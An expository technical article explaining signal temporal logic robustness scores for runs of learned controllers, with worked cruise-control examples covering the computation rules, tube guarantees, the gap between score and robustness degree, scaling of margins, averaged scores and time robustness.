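# Robustness Scores for Learned Controllers: Measuring How Well a Formal Specification Is Satisfied

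## Learned controllers, formal requirements and the idea of a margin

A robustness score is a signed number that measures how well one recorded run of a system meets a requirement written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. A positive score means the run met the requirement, a negative score means it did not, and the size of the number gives the margin. The idea grew out of work on control systems, electronic circuits and biochemical models. Engineers now also apply it to controllers produced by training, whose inner workings nobody can read like an ordinary program.

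### Controllers, runs and traces

A controller is a program that takes in measurements of a physical system and sends commands back to it. In a car with adaptive cruise control, the controller measures the car's speed and the distance to the car ahead, and sends commands to the throttle and brake. An engineer can write such a program by hand as a set of rules or equations, whereas a learned controller gets its behaviour from training. It is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers that are tuned on recorded examples or in simulated practice. The trained controller may drive well, but a reviewer cannot find a line in it that gives the rule for keeping a distance.

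The controller and the car form a closed loop, in which each reacts to the other. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write one time step of such a loop as

next x = x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ

Here x is the list of numbers that describe the system at one moment, such as positions and speeds. F(x) stands for the physics, u(x) for the command that the network computes from x, and B for the way commands act on the system. The disturbance is ε and the length of the step is δ. Each command affects the next x, which the network then takes as input, so a small error at one step can grow or fade over later steps. We can't tell which will happen by examining the network alone.

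A run is one execution of the closed loop from one starting state under one set of conditions. Its trace is the record of the measured quantities over time. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) defines a trace as the starting state together with the input and output signals, which are sampled at discrete times when they come from an experiment. For the cruise controller, the input could be the speed of the car ahead and the output the gap between the two cars. In practice, a trace is a table of numbers with a time for each row. It includes nothing from inside the network, so the same analysis works for hand-written and learned controllers.

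### Why engineers test from outside

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) contrasts testing, which checks one particular input, with formal verification, which proves that the network behaves correctly for every input in a region. For a controller, the proof must cover the closed loop as well as the network. Verification tools for closed loops therefore compute, step by step, a set that contains every state the system could have reached. They deliberately make this set somewhat too large. The system is safe if the set contains no unsafe states, but the result is inconclusive if it does, because the enlargement alone may have added them.

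The enlargements also add up. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery controller, notes that approximation errors compound over successive steps, which limits this type of tool to a finite stretch of time. Akinwande and colleagues call scalability "the central obstacle". In their comparison of six tools, theirs finished a proof in half a second on a cruise-control benchmark with six state variables and 50 time steps. Four others took between 10 and 111 seconds, and the sixth was inconclusive. No tool certified a quadrotor with twelve state variables over the same number of steps. None certified a spacecraft docking task with only four variables either, so the difficulty does not depend only on the number of variables.

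Proof is thus feasible for a simple cruise controller, provided that the tester has the network's weights and the car's equations. Many testers have neither. They may have a simulator that they can run but not inspect, or a controller that steers from camera images, for which the equations would also have to describe how the images arise. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) treats the simulator as a function that maps a starting state and an input signal to an output signal. That is enough for testing and for falsification, the search for a run that violates a requirement, but the tester loses the guarantee that a proof would give. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) classes falsification among the methods that find faults well but offer weaker assurance than proof.

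### From sentences to formulas

A requirement needs an exact form before anyone can check a trace against it. In *Logic-VLA*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a drone told to circle a table. The drone can do that and still fly too close to the table or return to base too late. The researchers argue that such conditions are hard to state unambiguously or evaluate precisely in plain language.

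Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for conditions of this type. Its basic parts are predicates, which are inequalities on measured quantities, such as "the speed is at most 30 metres per second" or "the distance to the table is at least one metre". The words "not", "and" and "or" combine predicates as in ordinary logic. Temporal operators specify when conditions must hold, each over an interval measured from the time at which the formula is evaluated. "Always" means at every moment in the interval, and "eventually" means at least at one moment in it. "Until" requires one condition to hold up to a moment in the interval when a second condition holds. Papers usually abbreviate "always" to G or a small square, and "eventually" to F or a diamond.

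With m for a car's margin in metres, v for its speed and times in seconds, some sentences and their formulas look like this:

| Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|
| For 50 seconds the margin stays at or above zero. | always[0,50] (m ≥ 0) |
| At some moment in the first 10 seconds the margin reaches 5 metres. | eventually[0,10] (m ≥ 5) |
| Whenever the margin is down to 1 metre or less, it is back at 3 metres or more within two seconds. | always[0,48] (if m ≤ 1 then eventually[0,2] (m ≥ 3)) |
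| The margin stays at or above zero until the car has stopped, which happens within 50 seconds. | (m ≥ 0) until[0,50] (v ≤ 0) |

In the third formula, the outer interval ends at 48 seconds because a trace must be long enough to decide the formula, and a 50-second trace then still has room for the two-second grace period. "If A then B" is shorthand for "A is false or B is true", so the implication holds whenever the margin is above 1 metre, whatever happens afterwards.

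Operators can be nested, and requirements from engineering practice often need this. Maler and Ničković, who introduced STL, give the example of a signal x that has to settle after a trigger. Its absolute value must drop below 1 within 600 time units of the trigger and then stay there for at least 300 units. The formula has an "always" inside an "eventually", and an outer "always" applies the requirement to every trigger. Joining operators with "and" is simpler. *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026) joins an "eventually" and an "always" for a robot that has to reach a goal within five seconds and stay in a safe region throughout.

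### The cruise controller and its verdict

Take a car under a learned cruise controller. Its margin m(t) is the gap to the car ahead at time t minus the required gap, in metres. If the required gap is 30 metres and the real one is 34, then m is 4. A negative m does not mean a collision, only that the car is closer than it should be. The requirement is the first formula of the table: m must stay at or above zero for 50 seconds. Suppose that one run gives a trace with these samples of m, in order:

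6.0, 3.1, 0.4, 1.8, 5.2 metres

A real recording would have far more than five samples, but five keep the arithmetic simple. The car starts with more than the required gap, closes in until it has 40 centimetres to spare, and drops back again.

The pass-fail verdict is the yes-or-no answer to whether a trace satisfies a formula. All five samples are at or above zero, so this trace passes. A trace in which m never fell below 4 metres would get the same verdict. Similarly, a car that came ten centimetres too close for an instant gets the same "fail" as a car that hit the one in front.

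Donzé and Maler make this complaint about yes-or-no answers in general in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*. For the requirement x ≤ c, the verdict does not distinguish a value just above c from one far above it. Similarly, when a requirement sets a deadline, an event that comes a moment late, one that comes very late and one that never comes all count as the same violation. These differences matter, they argue, because physical systems are noisy, simulations contain numerical errors, and the constants in models and formulas are often guesses or estimates. An engineer who chose a required gap of 30 metres could perhaps have chosen 31, and the trace above would then fail, because every sample of m would be a metre lower.

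### Two signals that pass, one of them barely

The standard illustration comes from Fainekos and Pappas (2009), *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*. They plot two signals, s1 and s2, over ten time units and check both against the requirement that if the value drops below −10, it should also rise above 10 within 2 time units. In the notation above, this is an "always" around "if s ≤ −10 then eventually[0,2] (s ≥ 10)". Both signals satisfy the requirement, but they look quite different because s2 only barely does so. When Fainekos and Pappas add random noise of bounded size to s2, the requirement fails at one moment in the noisy copy. This can happen because a peak that only just clears 10 may no longer clear it after a small push downwards.

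The distance between two signals is the largest difference between them at any one moment. For a signal that satisfies the formula, the robustness degree is the distance to the nearest signals that violate it, which is the bound on the disturbance the signal can tolerate before the verdict changes. Any curve inside a tube of that radius around the plotted signal gets the same verdict, and for s2 the tube is thin.

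The robustness score is computed from the trace by taking minima and maxima of predicate margins, and for a satisfied formula it never exceeds the robustness degree. The names for these quantities vary across the literature. Fainekos and Pappas call the computed number a "robustness estimate", Donzé and Maler call it "space robustness", and *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) uses "robustness degree" for a number computed by recursion over the formula. In neural network research, "local robustness" usually means that an image classifier gives the same answer when the image changes slightly. A temporal logic robustness score is defined for a trace and a formula, so it can be high for a run of a controller whose network is not locally robust.

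### Where the score comes from

Amir Pnueli brought temporal logic into computer science in 1977 as a way to state how programs should behave. His logic dealt with sequences of discrete states and gave a yes-or-no answer. Later logics replaced the steps with real time, so that a formula could contain a deadline. In 2004, Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced STL, which used inequalities on real-valued signals in place of true-or-false statements but still gave a yes-or-no answer. Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas went beyond yes or no in 2006 with the robustness degree, which they defined for finite sequences of timed states and extended to continuous signals in 2009. They worked with metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL. Meanwhile, in systems biology, Rizk and colleagues measured how far the constants in a formula would have to change before a given trace satisfied it. Donzé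 and Maler restated the robustness degree for STL in 2010, and added a variant that measures how far events can shift in time before the verdict changes and a combined form that covers both space and time.

In 2026 several groups wrote such requirements for robot policies, as roboticists call learned controllers. These policies include vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Wang and colleagues gave a drone policy of this type an STL formula alongside its instruction. This raised the share of runs that satisfied the formula by 24.8 to 40.7 percentage points and lowered success at the ordinary task by at most 1.8 points. In *STeP*, Torshizi, Singh and colleagues (2026) have a vision-language model write the formula and track the robustness score while a robot arm moves, although most of the low-level control is conventional rather than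 learned. *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the instruction with a temporal-logic formula and judges the policy by task success, without a robustness score.

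## How the score of one run is computed and what it guarantees

The calculation of a robustness score starts with the formula's predicates and works outwards, one operator at a time, until a single number remains.

Donzé and Maler derive the rules by writing +1 for true and −1 for false. "Not" then flips the sign. "A and B" is the smaller of the two values, because it is +1 only if both are, and "A or B" is the larger. "Always" amounts to an "and" over every moment in its interval, so it takes the smallest value there, while "eventually" amounts to an "or" and takes the largest. To turn the verdict into a score, they keep these rules and replace each predicate's +1 or −1 with its margin, the amount by which the inequality holds or fails.

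### The rules and the running example

Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2016), in *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Discrete Average Space Robustness*, state the rules for sampled traces, where the smallest and largest values come from a finite list:

| Formula | Score at time t |
|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ 0 | f(x) at time t |
| not A | the score of A with its sign flipped |
| A and B | the smaller of the two scores |
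| A or B | the larger of the two scores |
| always[a,b] A | the smallest score of A between t+a and t+b |
| eventually[a,b] A | the largest score of A between t+a and t+b |
| A until[a,b] B | for each moment s between t+a and t+b, the smaller of B's score at s and A's lowest score from t to s; then the largest of these results |

Any inequality can be rearranged to fit the top row. "The speed is at most 30 metres per second" becomes 30 − v ≥ 0, so a car at 28 has a margin of 2. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so by the rule for "or" its score is the larger of B's score and the negative of A's score.

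In the cruise requirement the predicate is m ≥ 0, so the margin at each sample is m itself. The score for "always" is the margin at the worst moment, which here is the smallest of 6.0, 3.1, 0.4, 1.8 and 5.2, or 0.4 metres. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) has a similar case, in which a robot should always stay near a wifi router and the score of a failed path is the margin at its furthest point from the router.

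A positive average would not guarantee that the run passed. The mean of the five margins is 3.3 metres. If the third margin were −0.4 metres, the run would fail, but the mean would still be 3.14 metres. Lindemann and Dimarogonas use averages to make their planner faster, and have to add constraints for this reason.

Now add a second requirement, that at some moment the car's speed comes within 1 metre per second of the speed the driver set. The predicate margin is 1 minus the speed error:

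| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin m (metres) | 6.0 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 5.2 |
| Speed error (metres per second) | 4 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 1 minus the speed error | −3 | −1.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

"Eventually" takes the largest value in the bottom row, so this requirement scores 0.8. The two negative entries don't lower the score, because the requirement only has to hold at one moment. Combining the two requirements with "and" gives the smaller of 0.4 and 0.8, which is 0.4, although this compares metres with metres per second.

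As an example of "until", suppose that m has to stay at or above zero until the speed is within 1 metre per second of the set speed. Each sample is a possible end of the wait, and its value is the smaller of the speed margin at that sample and the lowest m so far. The first two values are negative. The third is 0.3, the smaller of 0.3 and 0.4. The fourth is 0.4, the smaller of 0.8 and 0.4, and the fifth is 0.1. The score is the largest of these values, 0.4.

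Definitions of "until" differ over whether A must still hold at the moment B takes over. Lindemann and Dimarogonas include that moment in the score, whereas Donzé and Maler leave it out. *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) gives versions of both types. Both types give the same score on this trace. If the third speed error had been 0.1, the score would be 0.4 with that moment included and 0.9 without it, because the car would have reached its set speed at the same sample as its closest approach. Two tools can therefore give different scores for the same trace and what looks like the same formula.

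The same rules apply to nested operators. The inner formula gets a score at every sample, and the outer operator combines those scores. For example, the requirement that m may drop below 1 metre, but never at two samples in a row, can be written as an "always" over the first four samples around an "eventually" that covers the current sample and the next. Suppose the margins of m ≥ 1 are 5.0, 2.1, −0.6, 0.8 and 4.2. The "eventually" takes the larger margin in each neighbouring pair, which gives 5.0, 2.1, 0.8 and 4.2. The "always" takes the smallest of these, so the formula scores 0.8. A plain "always m ≥ 1" scores −0.6 on the same trace.

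### The tube around a trace

Fainekos and Pappas prove that the score gives a guarantee for every formula in their logic. If a trace's score is not zero, any trace that differs from it by less than the score's absolute value at every moment gets the same verdict. These traces fill a tube around the original. For the cruise controller, the tube extends 0.4 metres above and below the recorded m. Lowering every sample by 0.39 metres leaves 0.01 at the third sample, so the trace still passes. Lowering every sample by 0.41 metres leaves −0.01 there, so the trace fails.

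The minimum or maximum of a list of numbers cannot change by more than the largest change in any entry, and flipping a sign does not alter the size of a change. If every predicate margin changes by less than 0.4, the score therefore also changes by less than 0.4, however many operators the specification contains, so a score of 0.4 would stay positive.

A negative score gives the same kind of guarantee. The score of −0.6 for "always m ≥ 1" means that every trace within 0.6 metres of the recorded one also breaks that requirement. The guarantee covers only traces inside the tube, and a trace outside it can pass or fail. If the car had kept ten metres more distance throughout, the trace would lie far outside the tube and pass easily.

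The error the tube allows in each measurement depends on the predicate. Donzé and Maler state the guarantee in terms of predicate values, which are often calculated from several measurements. Suppose the required gap is the distance the car covers in two seconds, so that m is the gap minus 2v, where v is the car's speed. An error of 0.4 metres in the gap then uses up the whole margin. So does an error of 0.2 metres per second in the speed, or an error of 0.2 metres in the gap combined with one of 0.1 metres per second in the speed. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026) gives a general form of this for systems with random behaviour. The scores of two traces differ by at most a constant times the largest distance between the traces, and the constant depends on the formula and on how steeply its predicates respond to the measurements.

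Fainekos and Pappas avoid the conversion by defining a predicate's margin as the distance from the current state to the nearest state where the predicate changes its truth value. *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (2021) uses straight-line distance to score six robot trajectories this way. One crosses a forbidden region and scores −0.15, another barely avoids it and scores 0.01, and the remaining four score 0.25. All five trajectories with positive scores pass, but the tube around the one that scores 0.01 is 25 times thinner than the tubes around the other four.

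### Why zero settles nothing

Suppose the third sample of m had been exactly 0. The requirement that m always be at or above zero then holds, and the stricter requirement that m always be above zero fails. Both score 0, because the score measures distance to the edge of a set, and that distance is the same whether or not the edge belongs to the set. Fainekos and Pappas prove that a positive score implies a pass and a negative score a failure, but a score of zero is compatible with either. A score of zero also gives no tube around the trace, because the tube's radius would be zero.

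Papers often decide by convention whether a score of zero counts as satisfaction, and the conventions differ. Donzé and Maler count it as satisfaction. *Differentiable SpaTiaL* (2026), which concerns robot manipulation, counts only a positive score and calls this a convention. *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026) goes further and states that a signal satisfies a formula if and only if its score is positive.

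Always counting a score of zero as true, or always as false, gives the wrong verdict on some formulas. When m is 0, "m ≥ 0" is true and "not (m ≥ 0)" is false, yet both score 0. A tester who needs a verdict when the score is zero has to evaluate the formula by the ordinary yes-or-no rules, and even then a tiny change in the trace may reverse the verdict.

### The score and the robustness degree

The tube given by the score is safe, but it may be thinner than the one given by the robustness degree, the exact distance to a change of verdict. For a trace that violates the formula, the degree has a minus sign. Fainekos and Pappas prove that the score always lies between zero and the degree. For a satisfied formula, therefore,

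0 ≤ score ≤ robustness degree

and for a violated formula both inequalities turn round.

People compute the score because the degree is usually infeasible to compute. The degree depends on the set of all traces that satisfy the formula, and that set generally has no convenient description. *Robustness Analysis for Value-Freezing Signal Temporal Logic* (2013) calls it desirable to define robustness as the exact distance, but not feasible to compute it. For a short sampled trace, Fainekos and Pappas show how to compute the degree by listing every combination of true and false predicates that would satisfy the formula. Two predicates give four possible combinations per sample, so there are 1,024 for five samples and about 10³⁰ for fifty.

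They apply this method to a trace of two samples, 1 and 0.5. The formula requires the value to lie between 1 and 2 until it is at least 0 and less than 1. The trace satisfies the formula with a degree of 0.5, but the min-max rules give 0 because the first sample is exactly on the border between the two ranges. Lowering that sample slightly would move it from the first range into the second, so the formula would still hold. The rules don't account for this because they combine the two margins regardless of which range a changed value would enter.

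The same thing happens in a simpler example from their paper. A signal stays at 0 forever, and the requirement is that at every moment it lies between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. The nearest edge of each range is 1 unit from 0, so the score is 1. But a signal that drops just below −1 leaves only the first range and is still well inside the second. To violate the requirement, the signal must be outside both ranges at the same moment, which requires moving it 2 units, so the degree is 2.

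In a more extreme example, the requirement is that at every moment the value is at least 0 or at most 0. Every signal satisfies this, so the degree is infinite. But a signal that stays at 0 scores 0, because the score is the larger of the two margins and both are 0.

Such wording can appear in real requirements. For example, a specification for the cruise controller might require the car to always be in at least one of two modes: "following", with a gap of 20 to 40 metres, or "free driving", with a gap of at least 35 metres. Together the modes permit any gap of 20 metres or more. A car that holds a gap of 37 metres is 17 metres from a violation, but it scores 3, the larger of its distances from the upper limit for following (3 metres) and the lower limit for free driving (2 metres). A car that holds a gap of 30 metres gets a higher score, 10, even though it is only 10 metres from a violation.

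Fainekos and Pappas prove that the score equals the degree if the trace satisfies a formula built only from predicates, "and" and "always", with any "not" applied directly to a predicate. The cruise requirement has this form, so 0.4 metres is the exact distance from the recorded m to a violation. By symmetry, the score and degree are also equal if the trace violates a formula that uses "or" and "eventually" in place of "and" and "always".

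The score can still equal the degree when a formula contains other operators. The requirement that m is never below 1 metre at two samples in a row contains an "eventually", and its score was 0.8. Lowering the whole trace by slightly more than 0.8 metres breaks the requirement, so the degree is also 0.8. The same argument works for any formula without "not" whose predicates all set lower limits on the same quantity. With a single measured quantity, the score and the degree can differ only if the predicates limit it in opposite directions, such as the upper limit on the gap in one mode and the lower limit in the other.

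The score can mislead in the same way when a specification contradicts itself. No trace can satisfy "m is always at least 1 and at most −1", but a trace where m stays at 0 scores only −1, so a reader could wrongly conclude that changing m by one metre would satisfy the specification.

A low positive score has two possible explanations when the formula contains "or", "eventually", "until" or "if ... then". The trace may be close to a violation, or the formula may divide one permitted region into overlapping or touching pieces. To check, the tester can merge the pieces and score the trace again. Formulas that are true for exactly the same traces have the same degree, and each formula's score on a passing trace is a lower bound on that degree, so the tester can keep the largest score. If "20 to 40 or at least 35" becomes "at least 20", the car at 37 metres scores 17.

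### Changing the trace and changing the run

The guarantee compares a finished recording with other possible recordings. In a closed loop, the effect of an error depends on where it enters. Suppose a roadside camera records the gap with an error of up to 0.2 metres at any moment, and the controller never receives the camera's data. If the required gap is fixed and the score is 0.4, the true gap also met the requirement at every recorded sample, although the recording may miss what happened between samples. If the car's own radar is wrong by 0.2 metres, the controller acts on the error, and the car moves differently from then on.

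The new trace can easily differ from the original by more than the score. If the wrong reading makes the controller brake half a second later while the car is closing in on the one ahead at 5 metres per second, the car gets about 2.5 metres closer, roughly six times the margin of 0.4. The guarantee about the original trace still holds, but the new trace lies outside the tube. A change in the network's weights, the road surface or the behaviour of the car ahead can have the same effect. A delay can also move a trace outside the tube without changing its shape, because the distance compares the two traces at the same moments.

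Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how far apart such runs can drift. They trained controllers by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) on seven simulated tasks, then shifted the starting state by 10⁻⁴ units and tracked the difference between runs over 1,000 steps. On tasks with few variables, such as balancing a pole on a cart, controllers from two of the three training methods brought the runs back together. On the walking and running tasks, the runs drifted apart exponentially with all three methods. In one example, a two-legged walker started with its torso tilted 0.0005 degrees more or less, and after about 50 steps the runs differed clearly, as did the total reward.

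Extra training can reduce the effect. *GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026) continued to train existing controllers with a reward for staying near one successful run. For a walking humanoid trained with Soft Actor-Critic, the Lyapunov exponent, which is the rate at which a tiny difference grows, fell from 0.19 to 0.0034. If we read these as rates per simulation step, a difference of 10⁻⁴ would grow to 1 in about 48 steps before the extra training and in about 2,700 after it. The paper also reports roughly a tenfold reduction for a second training method, Proximal Policy Optimisation, but its figures show less than a fourfold reduction on five tasks and a slight rise on the sixth.

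These results concern walking robots, and the exponent covers every part of the state, including parts a requirement may ignore. For example, two runs of a walker can step at different times while both keep the torso upright. A cruise controller has few variables, so it may behave more like the pole on the cart. A tester cannot tell from one run and its score which case applies.

Fainekos and Pappas give the condition under which a score extends to other runs. If every nearby starting state leads to a trace that stays within a distance δ of the recorded one, and the score is greater than δ, then all those runs satisfy the requirement. Checking this condition also requires δ, a property of the closed loop that is usually unavailable for a black box.

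In *DRYVR*, Fan, Qi and colleagues (2017) estimate δ by assuming that the distance between two traces after t seconds is at most K·e^(γt) times the initial distance, and fitting K and γ to pairs of simulated traces. The result depends strongly on γ. Take K = 2 and a run of 50 seconds. With γ = 0.02 per second, the initial distance grows at most 5.4 times, so a score of 0.4 metres covers starting gaps that differ by up to about 7 centimetres, if everything else about the start is the same. With γ = 0.1 per second, the distance grows up to 297 times, and the same score covers a difference of little more than a millimetre.

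In the experiments, 15 to 20 traces were typically enough to fit a bound that held in nearly all further simulations. But the bound is statistical, and the conclusion is sound only if the bound is correct. The systems tested also had a known diagram of when the control switches modes, such as from cruising to braking, and each mode had its own fitted bound. A neural network has no such diagram. If it brakes hard above some threshold that none of the traces crossed, the fitted bound will be too small.

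A few researchers define a margin for the controller itself. In *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers*, Ait Si, Girard and Saoud (2026) look for the largest system disturbance under which the same controller still meets its specification. This is closer to what many people expect "robust controller" to mean. However, their method uses the sets of states from which an algorithm constructed the controller, and a trained network is not constructed this way.

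A run can score high even if the network lacks local robustness or adversarial robustness, which is robustness to small, deliberate changes to the input. Young and Pugeault review adversarial attacks, including one by Huang and colleagues that made trained controllers perform much worse by adding a little carefully chosen noise to every observation. A robust network can also have a low score. For example, a controller that never brakes is perfectly robust to adversarial noise if it ignores its inputs, but its score turns negative as soon as it comes too close to a slower car.

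## Why equal scores can describe different behaviour

Computing a robustness score only involves taking minimums or maximums and flipping signs, so the score of a sampled trace is always the margin of one predicate at one moment, possibly with its sign flipped. The other margins can change without affecting the score, as long as none of them becomes the new minimum or maximum. Two runs can therefore behave very differently and still have the same score.

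### Margins in different units

Suppose a car must keep its speed below 120 km/h and its engine speed below 4,750 revolutions per minute (rpm) throughout a run. In run A the smallest margins are 2 km/h and 40 rpm, and in run B they are 2 km/h and 3 rpm. Both runs score 2, the smaller of the two numbers, although the engine came much closer to its limit in run B.

Comparing 2 km/h with 40 rpm has no physical meaning, and the result depends on the units. In revolutions per second, the engine margins are 0.67 in run A and 0.05 in run B, and these become the scores. In revolutions per hour, the engine margins are 2,400 and 180, and both runs score 2 again. Changing the units doesn't change the verdict, because multiplying a margin by a positive number never changes its sign.

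In *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) describe the scale problem, in which one quantity in a score masks another because their magnitudes differ. In their example, a car's speed must exceed 20 km/h whenever its engine runs above 4,000 rpm. The score at each moment is the larger of 4,000 minus the engine speed and the car's speed minus 20. The first number can be in the thousands while the second is in the tens, so at 1,000 rpm a parked car and a car at 100 km/h both score 3,000. The researchers add that replacing the minimum and maximum with products and sums does not solve the problem.

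A common remedy is to normalise, which means dividing each margin by some reference value before combining them. With the limits as reference values, runs A and B look like this:

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Speed margin | 2 km/h | 2 km/h |
| Engine margin | 40 rpm | 3 rpm |
| Score without scaling | 2 | 2 |
| Speed margin divided by 120 | 0.0167 | 0.0167 |
| Engine margin divided by 4,750 | 0.0084 | 0.0006 |
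| Score after scaling | 0.0084 | 0.0006 |

The engine requirement now determines the score in both runs, and run B's score is about one thirteenth of run A's. The guarantee about nearby traces still holds, but the permitted error now differs between vehicle speed and engine speed. For run A, the unscaled score allows errors of up to 2 km/h in vehicle speed and 2 rpm in engine speed, while the scaled score allows about 1 km/h and 40 rpm.

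The limit is not always a usable reference value. In the cruise requirement m ≥ 0, the limit is zero, so the margin cannot be divided by it. For a temperature, the result depends on where the scale puts zero. A margin of 2 degrees below a limit of 100 °C gives 0.02, but in kelvins the limit is about 373 and the same margin gives about 0.005.

*Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) divides each margin by the range of its quantity instead. In its example, a robot's position runs from 0 to 10 and must exceed 5, while its battery level runs from 0 to 100 and must exceed 30. At position 6, the unscaled score is 1 for every whole-number battery level from 31 to 100. With scaling, the position margin is 0.1. At a battery level of 80, the battery margin is 0.5, so the position still sets the score. At a level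 of 31, the battery margin is 0.01, so the score falls to 0.01.

An engineer could also divide by the measurement error. If the speedometer can be wrong by 1 km/h and the rev counter by 50 rpm, run A scores 0.8 and run B scores 0.06. If the rev counter is instead accurate to 1 rpm, both runs score 2, because even the 3 rpm in run B is three times the possible error.

Each of these choices is a judgement about which margins are equally important, so none is correct in general. Dividing by the limits treats 1.2 km/h and 47.5 rpm as equivalent, since each is 1% of its limit. That may be wrong if the engine breaks just above 4,750 rpm but the car can safely do 130 km/h. The choice can also change which of two runs ranks higher, so a tester should make it before seeing the results.

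Scaling also matters for falsification, because a search guided by the score cannot use a margin that another margin masks. Zhang and colleagues avoid comparing the margins directly. Their search works on one part of the formula at a time and chooses the part by its relative progress, which is the drop from its highest score so far to its latest, divided by the highest. If the engine margin has fallen from 400 to 40 rpm, the progress is 0.9, and it would be the same in revolutions per hour. Later methods use yes-or-no verdicts for some parts of a formula and compute a score only for the others. For a single finished run, a simpler way to avoid the comparison is to report each requirement's score separately, in its own unit.

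### One bad moment or forty bad seconds

Even with one requirement and one unit, the minimum does not depend on how long the margin stays small. Suppose one car under cruise control has a margin m of 5 metres for nearly the whole 50 seconds but drops to 0.1 metres for a tenth of a second. Another car stays between 0.1 and 0.2 metres for 40 seconds. Both score 0.1, and both have the same guarantee, because it allows for an error at the worst possible moment. But a momentary error of 0.3 metres at a random time would probably break the requirement in the second run and probably do no harm in the first.

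Mehdipour and colleagues propose a score that takes every moment into account. It replaces the minimum and maximum with two types of average, the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean (the N-th root of a product of N numbers). All quantities are first normalised, so that margins lie between −1 and 1. For "always" over N samples with margins r₁ to r_N, the score is

((1 + r₁)·(1 + r₂)·…·(1 + r_N))^(1/N) − 1 if every margin is positive,

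(the sum of the negative margins) / N otherwise.

"And" works the same way, with one margin for each part of the formula. For "or" and "eventually", if any margin is positive, the score is the sum of the positive margins divided by N. Otherwise it is 1 minus the N-th root of the product of (1 − r) over all margins r.

For the cruise controller, assume that m can range from −10 to 10 metres. Normalising then means dividing each margin by 20 metres. The first trace below is the original. In the second, the car stays close for three samples instead of one, and in the third, it comes 0.4 metres too close at one sample.

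| Samples of m (metres) | Minimum, divided by 20 | Averaged score |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0, 3.1, 0.4, 1.8, 5.2 | 0.02 | 0.160 |
| 6.0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 5.2 | 0.02 | 0.117 |
| 6.0, 3.1, −0.4, 1.8, 5.2 | −0.02 | −0.004 |

The averaged score separates the first two traces, which the minimum does not. Unlike the plain mean, it also has the right sign for the third, because it excludes positive margins whenever any margin is zero or negative.

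Mehdipour and colleagues state as a theorem that the averaged score is positive exactly when the ordinary score is positive, and negative exactly when it is negative. This can fail when a margin is exactly zero. For example, an "eventually" requirement over two samples with margins 0 and −0.5 has an ordinary score of 0, and it holds because their paper defines predicates with "at least". The published formula gives 1 − √1.5, or about −0.22, which wrongly indicates a violation. This will rarely matter for measured data, but a tester should check zero margins separately.

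More seriously, averaging removes the guarantee about nearby traces. In one of the paper's examples, a signal must always stay above 0.5. Its margin is 0.5 at four samples and 0.1 at the fifth, so its ordinary score is 0.1 and its averaged score is 0.41. Lowering the fifth sample by 0.2 breaks the requirement, even though 0.2 is less than the averaged score. This contradicts the paper's later claim that no perturbation up to the averaged score can change the verdict.

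For "always" and "and", the averaged score can be higher than the ordinary score, because the average of several positive margins is usually higher than the smallest one. For "eventually" and "or", it is never higher, because an average can't exceed the largest margin. Suppose one signal meets an "eventually" condition at one sample out of four and another meets it at all four, each time with a margin of 0.5. Both have an ordinary score of 0.5, but the first has an averaged score of 0.125 and the second has 0.5.

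Averaging can also reverse a ranking. A car that keeps m at 1 metre throughout the run has an averaged score of 0.05, below the original trace's 0.160, even though its closest approach leaves 1 metre instead of 0.4. The averaged score also depends on the recording's length. If the violation in the third trace were one sample out of fifty, it would score −0.0004 instead of −0.004, because the same sum is divided by a larger N.

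The averaged score is therefore more useful for comparing runs of equal length than for stating a safety margin. To describe a single run, a tester can give the ordinary score and how long the car spent near the limit, such as "0.1 metres, with 40 seconds below 0.2 metres". This keeps the ordinary score's guarantee and is easier to interpret than an average.

### Margins in time

A run can also satisfy a requirement by a wide margin but only just before the deadline. Suppose that a car must come within 1 metre per second of its set speed at some moment in the first 10 seconds. One car gets there after 4 seconds and another after 9.9 seconds. If the smallest speed error before the deadline is 0.2 metres per second in both runs, both score 0.8. But a delay of 0.2 seconds would make the second car fail, while the first would still pass with a delay of almost 6 seconds.

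Donzé and Maler's time robustness measures how far events can shift in time before the verdict changes. Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues worked out its properties in *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022). To find the tolerance to delays, one measures at each moment how long each predicate has had its current truth value. This duration counts as positive if the predicate is true and negative if it is false. The durations then replace the margins in the usual minima and maxima.

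At the 10-second deadline, the speed condition has been true for 6 seconds in the first run and 0.1 seconds in the second. These are the largest values in the interval, so they are the time robustness of the two runs.

Looking forward from each moment instead shows how much earlier events could happen without violating the requirement. Suppose a car keeps m above zero for the required 50 seconds, but m becomes negative at 52 seconds. The ordinary score does not reflect this, because it uses only the first 50 seconds. The forward time robustness is 2 seconds, since the requirement would fail if everything happened slightly more than 2 seconds earlier.

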